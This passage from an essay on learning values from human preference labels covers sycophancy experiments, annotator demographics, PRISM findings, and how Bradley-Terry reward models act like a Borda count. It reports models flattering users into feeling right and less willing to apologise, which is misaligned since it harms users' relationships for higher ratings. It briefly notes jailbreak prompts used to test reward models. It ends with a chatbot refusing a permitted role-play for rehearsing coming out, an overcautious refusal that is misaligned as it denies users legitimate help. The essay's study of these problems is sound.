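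One reply is that people in such dilemmas do eventually choose, and a chatbot also has to say something. Most comparisons are between two recipes or two summaries, for which one scale may be a good enough approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can approximate preferences, and they consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people will trade one value against another. Their objection applies to the harder cases. An annotator who can't weigh comfort against candour in the two answers about the mole must still pick one or declare a tie. Training on the pick would count it as a trade-off, though the annotator never made one. The dataset also wouldn't show that a good answer might lay out both considerations and leave the decision to the user.

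### Answers that people like and their effects

Annotators usually judge a text within minutes of reading it, before its effects on the reader appear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people favour answers that have bad effects on them, using three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes based on posts to a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either supported what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or challenged them. Participants in all three experiments then rated the response, how strongly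 they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table compares people who received affirming replies with those who received disapproving ones.

| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Across the three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. The effects on judgment were about as large when participants believed a person had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

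Ratings like these could teach a model to affirm people in ways that make their conflicts harder to resolve. However, each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show which kind people would pick when comparing both, as annotators do. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the effects of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as support.

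It is also less clear whether the affirmed participants were worse off in the real conflicts. Reddit users had at least judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but some participants in the real conflicts may have been right and had no reason to apologise. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, not what happened to the relationships.

Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have valued honesty and believed they were getting it. Similarly, the person with the mole may pick the reassuring answer because it sounds calm and well informed. If so, the label correctly records their preference, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that they care more about comfort than truth.

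A defender of preferences can suggest asking people again once they know how things turned out. The person with the mole could rate both answers after seeing a doctor, and the participants could rate the advice a month after the argument. This would bring the ratings closer to people's interests while still leaving the judgment to them. But it would be slow and expensive, and people often can't tell how much one piece of advice affected the outcome.

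Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose training a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and more specialised systems to meet the standards of their own roles. An annotator comparing the answers about the mole would then decide which one a conscientious adviser should give, and might choose the warning even if they would rather read the other answer. Edelman and colleagues want models to represent values and the reasons for them explicitly, though they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

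Some existing labels record judgments of this kind, because OpenAI and Anthropic told annotators which qualities to judge. Such a label is evidence of how the annotator understood the company's standard, but the annotator may not share that standard.

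## Whose preferences count and how they are combined

The fifth step in inferring values from choices is to assume that the combined labels represent the people the model will affect. Even if every choice between responses revealed a value, the developer would know only the values of the annotators, who number just a few dozen in some influential datasets, and would have to fit them all into one reward model. The annotators may not represent the people the model will affect. Even if they do, the usual way of combining labels can rank first a response that most of them would vote against.

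### Who labeled the early datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on small teams for their early preference data. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI hired 56 contractors, who compared answers that a model had written using a web browser. The table shows what the two companies published about their annotators.

| Dataset | Annotators | Published details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | Contractors, 21 of whom answered a survey | 45% American, 30% Filipino; 62% women |
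| WebGPT, 2021 | 56 contractors | Usually had a degree; five people supplied about half the data |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a survey | 53% Southeast Asian by ethnicity, 17% American by nationality; about 90% had a degree |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Crowdworkers and freelancers | About 20 US-based workers produced some 80% of the early data |

A few people can dominate even a small team. If the five busiest WebGPT contractors each supplied a tenth of the data and the other 51 shared the rest equally, the labels would represent about as many opinions as those of 18 people who each did the same amount of work. (The calculation divides one by the sum of everyone's squared share.)

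These annotators were mostly educated English speakers paid to follow a company's instructions. The customers who wrote most of InstructGPT's prompts weren't typical of the public either, because OpenAI had admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect when people might disagree about how it should behave. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI later followed this advice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 or later work.

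A narrow group of annotators does less harm if other people would make the same choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted new contractors' choices well, but OpenAI had hired those contractors in the same way as the original ones. PRISM is a harder test because its participants came from many countries and often discussed subjects that people disagree about.

### What PRISM found

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and the US. Each sample needed at least 300 people, so the two countries supplied 40% or more of the participants. The team set up 33 country studies for the rest of the world, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. The often-quoted figure of 75 countries refers to where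 participants were born. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. The team then asked each of them to have six conversations with the models: two about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team told the models to limit responses to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't influence the ratings.

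Participants' identities had a modest effect on what they asked about. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and people in the US asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. About 11% of the links the team tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But most groups of similar prompts came from people as varied as a random sample of participants. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, for instance. When different people asked the same question, they still disagreed about the responses.

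The ranking of the 21 models depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave very different rankings. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies and much worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

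In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing a model for everyone. They drew groups of participants at random, found the model that each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited other people. Larger representative groups were less likely to pick a poor model. In the US sample, models picked by 100 men suited the whole population less well than models picked by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the population better on average, but suited non-white participants less well.

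When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others drawn at random, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That seems right, but 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance, and the same model might still have beaten each rival in a two-way vote. PRISM's rankings are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but its finding that the choice of annotators affects which model ranks first probably still applies.

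### What participants said they wanted

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied a part of PRISM's survey that doesn't depend on any model's responses. Participants had written a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. A researcher read all 1,500 answers and recorded which of about 50 values each one asked for or rejected. (Hale also worked on PRISM.)

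| Value | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Sounding or acting human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails, such as refusals and warnings | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of participants, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to collect every side of a question and let the user decide. Others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed claims. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. A reward model trained on all their choices would have to reward one kind of "truthful" answer over another.

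It is less clear how often these definitions conflict. Most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many held each of the fuller definitions. Some definitions are compatible, since an answer can cite experts and also report several viewpoints, but others conflict. In one PRISM conversation, a participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines regarded the accurate replies as propaganda. Someone who trusts expert consensus would prefer those replies for the same reason this participant rejected them.

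The percentages mostly measure what came to participants' minds. They wrote about 40 words each, and many wouldn't have mentioned what they took for granted. When they rated the importance of factual answers from 0 to 100 in the same survey, the average was in the high 80s, which means that far more than 49% wanted factual answers. The counts are also approximate. A second researcher classified a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first (0.49 after correcting for chance).

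The disagreement over human-like behaviour is better evidence against a single standard, because people took opposite sides without prompting. Some wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, and others found this creepy. Many requests also came with conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked", which a choice between two responses can't record.

### How a single score can choose the less popular response

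Even a representative set of annotators will disagree, so the developer needs a way to combine their choices. Suppose there are three replies to the user who panicked about a presentation. Reply A is warm, B gives a short practical plan, and C is blunt. Sixty percent of annotators rank A over B over C, while the other 40% dislike warmth and rank B over C over A.

Reply A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, so it would win a vote against either rival. Everyone prefers B to C. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the average win rates are

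$$A:\ \frac{0.6+0.6}{2}=0.6 \qquad B:\ \frac{0.4+1}{2}=0.7 \qquad C:\ \frac{0.4+0}{2}=0.2$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model will score B highest. With A's score set to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. No set of three scores can match all three results, and the best fit matches none of them exactly.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
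| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reason lies in the loss function. With more than two responses, training may not match every predicted win rate to the actual one, but it does match the average for each response $y$:

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. B has the highest average because it beats C by such a wide margin, even though it loses to A.

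Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. For every 100 annotators, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when annotators disagree and all pairs are equally common.

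If the developer removes C, only the comparison of A with B remains, and A wins. Including C therefore changes which of the other two replies the policy learns to give, even though nobody ranks C first. C sits just below B in everyone's ranking, so it could be a clumsier version of the same plan. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding a few of them can change the winner. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider resistance to such copies important for chatbots and note that the Borda count does badly on it.

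The result also depends on how the developer samples pairs. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A would also come first if the developer collected several labels on each pair and kept only the majority's choice, as many do to reduce noise, because the data would then record A as beating both other responses every time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this seemingly technical step replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win.

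A is not necessarily the right answer. Forty percent of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a developer could reasonably prefer B as a reply that everyone finds acceptable. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland compromises. The problem is that developers who use the standard loss seldom choose the Borda count deliberately, and its result can depend on which other replies the models happened to write.

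The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Real training may therefore produce rankings that differ from the Borda count and are not necessarily better.

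### Hidden context and strength of preference

A model given each annotator's group could predict every choice in the example. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, which covers anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. When a reward model is trained on all of HH-RLHF, for example, its input doesn't show whether a label came from the helpfulness or harmlessness task.

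Hidden context can do more harm when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a minor nuisance, which costs them one point each. For the other 20% it is worth 10 points, because they may not be able to afford college without the grant. The average benefit is

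$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

so including the information does more good than harm. But 80% of the labels go against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always determine from such labels alone which response has the higher average benefit, even with unlimited data. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can at least distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing views, but only under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

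Ratings such as PRISM's do record strength of preference, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. They also allow people to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third evaluator can report 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. Using the median would prevent this because it is 6 in both cases, but it would also ignore how strongly the third evaluator objects.

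People can manipulate rankings too. If the 60% who like the warm reply falsely ranked the blunt one second, B would fall to 80 points and A would win with 120. Paid annotators have little reason to do this. Manipulation would be a more serious concern if the public knew that its votes decided how a widely used model behaved.

### Remedies and what they cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In the example, it could give A the top score with 60% probability and the bottom score with 40%, and give B and C fixed scores in between. This reproduces all three results exactly, which a single score per response can't do, and shows that A is the disputed response.

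They tested the method on HH-RLHF using jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one. A cautious version scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, so a response had to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness to get a high score.

| Reward model and training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
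|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version roughly halved the ordinary model's preference for harmful answers but was two points less accurate. Predicting a range without the caution didn't help. The experiment scored existing answers and didn't train a policy. The developers also knew which task each label came from, so they could have trained two reward models instead. The method is most useful when nobody recorded that context. Caution is a drawback when the disagreement is about taste. It would lower the score of a religious reply to a grieving user because secular annotators disliked it, even if this user wanted one.

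Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a voting rule openly. A jury would rank the responses to each prompt, the rule would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. A jury of five costs about five times as much as one annotator. The developer also has to pick a rule, and reasonable rules can produce different results. In their example, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of plausible requirements unless it lets one person decide everything.

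One alternative trains the policy directly on comparisons, aiming for responses that would win at least half the votes against those of any other policy. In the example, the policy would always give reply A, so the 40% who dislike warmth would get their least favourite reply every time. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would vary its answers among the three. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, if annotators reliably choose what suits them better, the worst-case loss of average benefit under this method is about half that under a single Bradley-Terry score.

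Developers could avoid that by training a separate reward model for each group, or adjusting one to each user. The 60% would get the warm reply, and the others would get the practical plan. This suits differences in tone, but there is little data on each person. Even in PRISM, the average participant held about five conversations and sent 18 messages. Developers therefore have to use other people's data as well, for example by treating each user as a mixture of a few common types. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

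Using separate models also doesn't settle decisions that people have to share. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government wanting one system for all its citizens. They add that models serving different groups may have to interact and could conflict.

Several of these remedies require the developer to record who made each choice. PRISM links every rating to a participant's pseudonymous profile, so researchers can give more weight to groups that the sample under-represents. Conitzer and colleagues suggest also training a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, then combining its predictions for a representative population. But those predictions may be poor. In PluriHarms, for example, annotators' traits explained very little of the variation in their ratings. Detailed profiles also put privacy at risk, particularly when the conversations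 are about religion or family.

### Standards that annotators don't set

Some people think developers should set certain standards regardless of what annotators prefer. Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that every preference should count. People may want things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human, and they may want things that are bad for others. A better voting rule won't solve the second problem if the people at risk don't take part, as with the possible victims when an Arena visitor votes for a response that helps with a dangerous request.

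In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to choose between responses. Its choices can replace human labels, so developers can rule out some behaviour even if most annotators would reward it.

The main objection is that this moves the choice of values from the annotators to the company. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call it "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when AI companies define truth and proper behaviour for a global audience. According to Conitzer and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers described their first set of principles as fairly ad hoc and chosen for research purposes. Anthropic later worked on a version with public input, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that only people in the US were included. Smart and colleagues cite a critic who thinks companies' commercial interests often turn alignment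 work into product development.

Written principles don't remove the problem of combining preferences either. Halpern and colleagues point out that people have to agree on the principles and that someone still has to decide what happens when two of them conflict.

The objection is serious, but it also applies to preference data. Developers already decide which contractors to hire, what to tell them, which responses to show and how to combine the labels. Outsiders can criticise a published principle more easily than a ranking that emerged from the choices of unnamed contractors. The case for fixed standards seems strongest where a response could seriously harm someone outside the conversation. It is much weaker for matters such as warmth or human-like speech, where users can have different settings without imposing them on anyone else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a similar proposal,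 in which users adjust a model within limits set by shared rules.

People would still disagree about those limits. Of the participants who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. One critic, who wanted to rehearse coming out, had asked a chatbot to play a transphobic parent, and it had refused.
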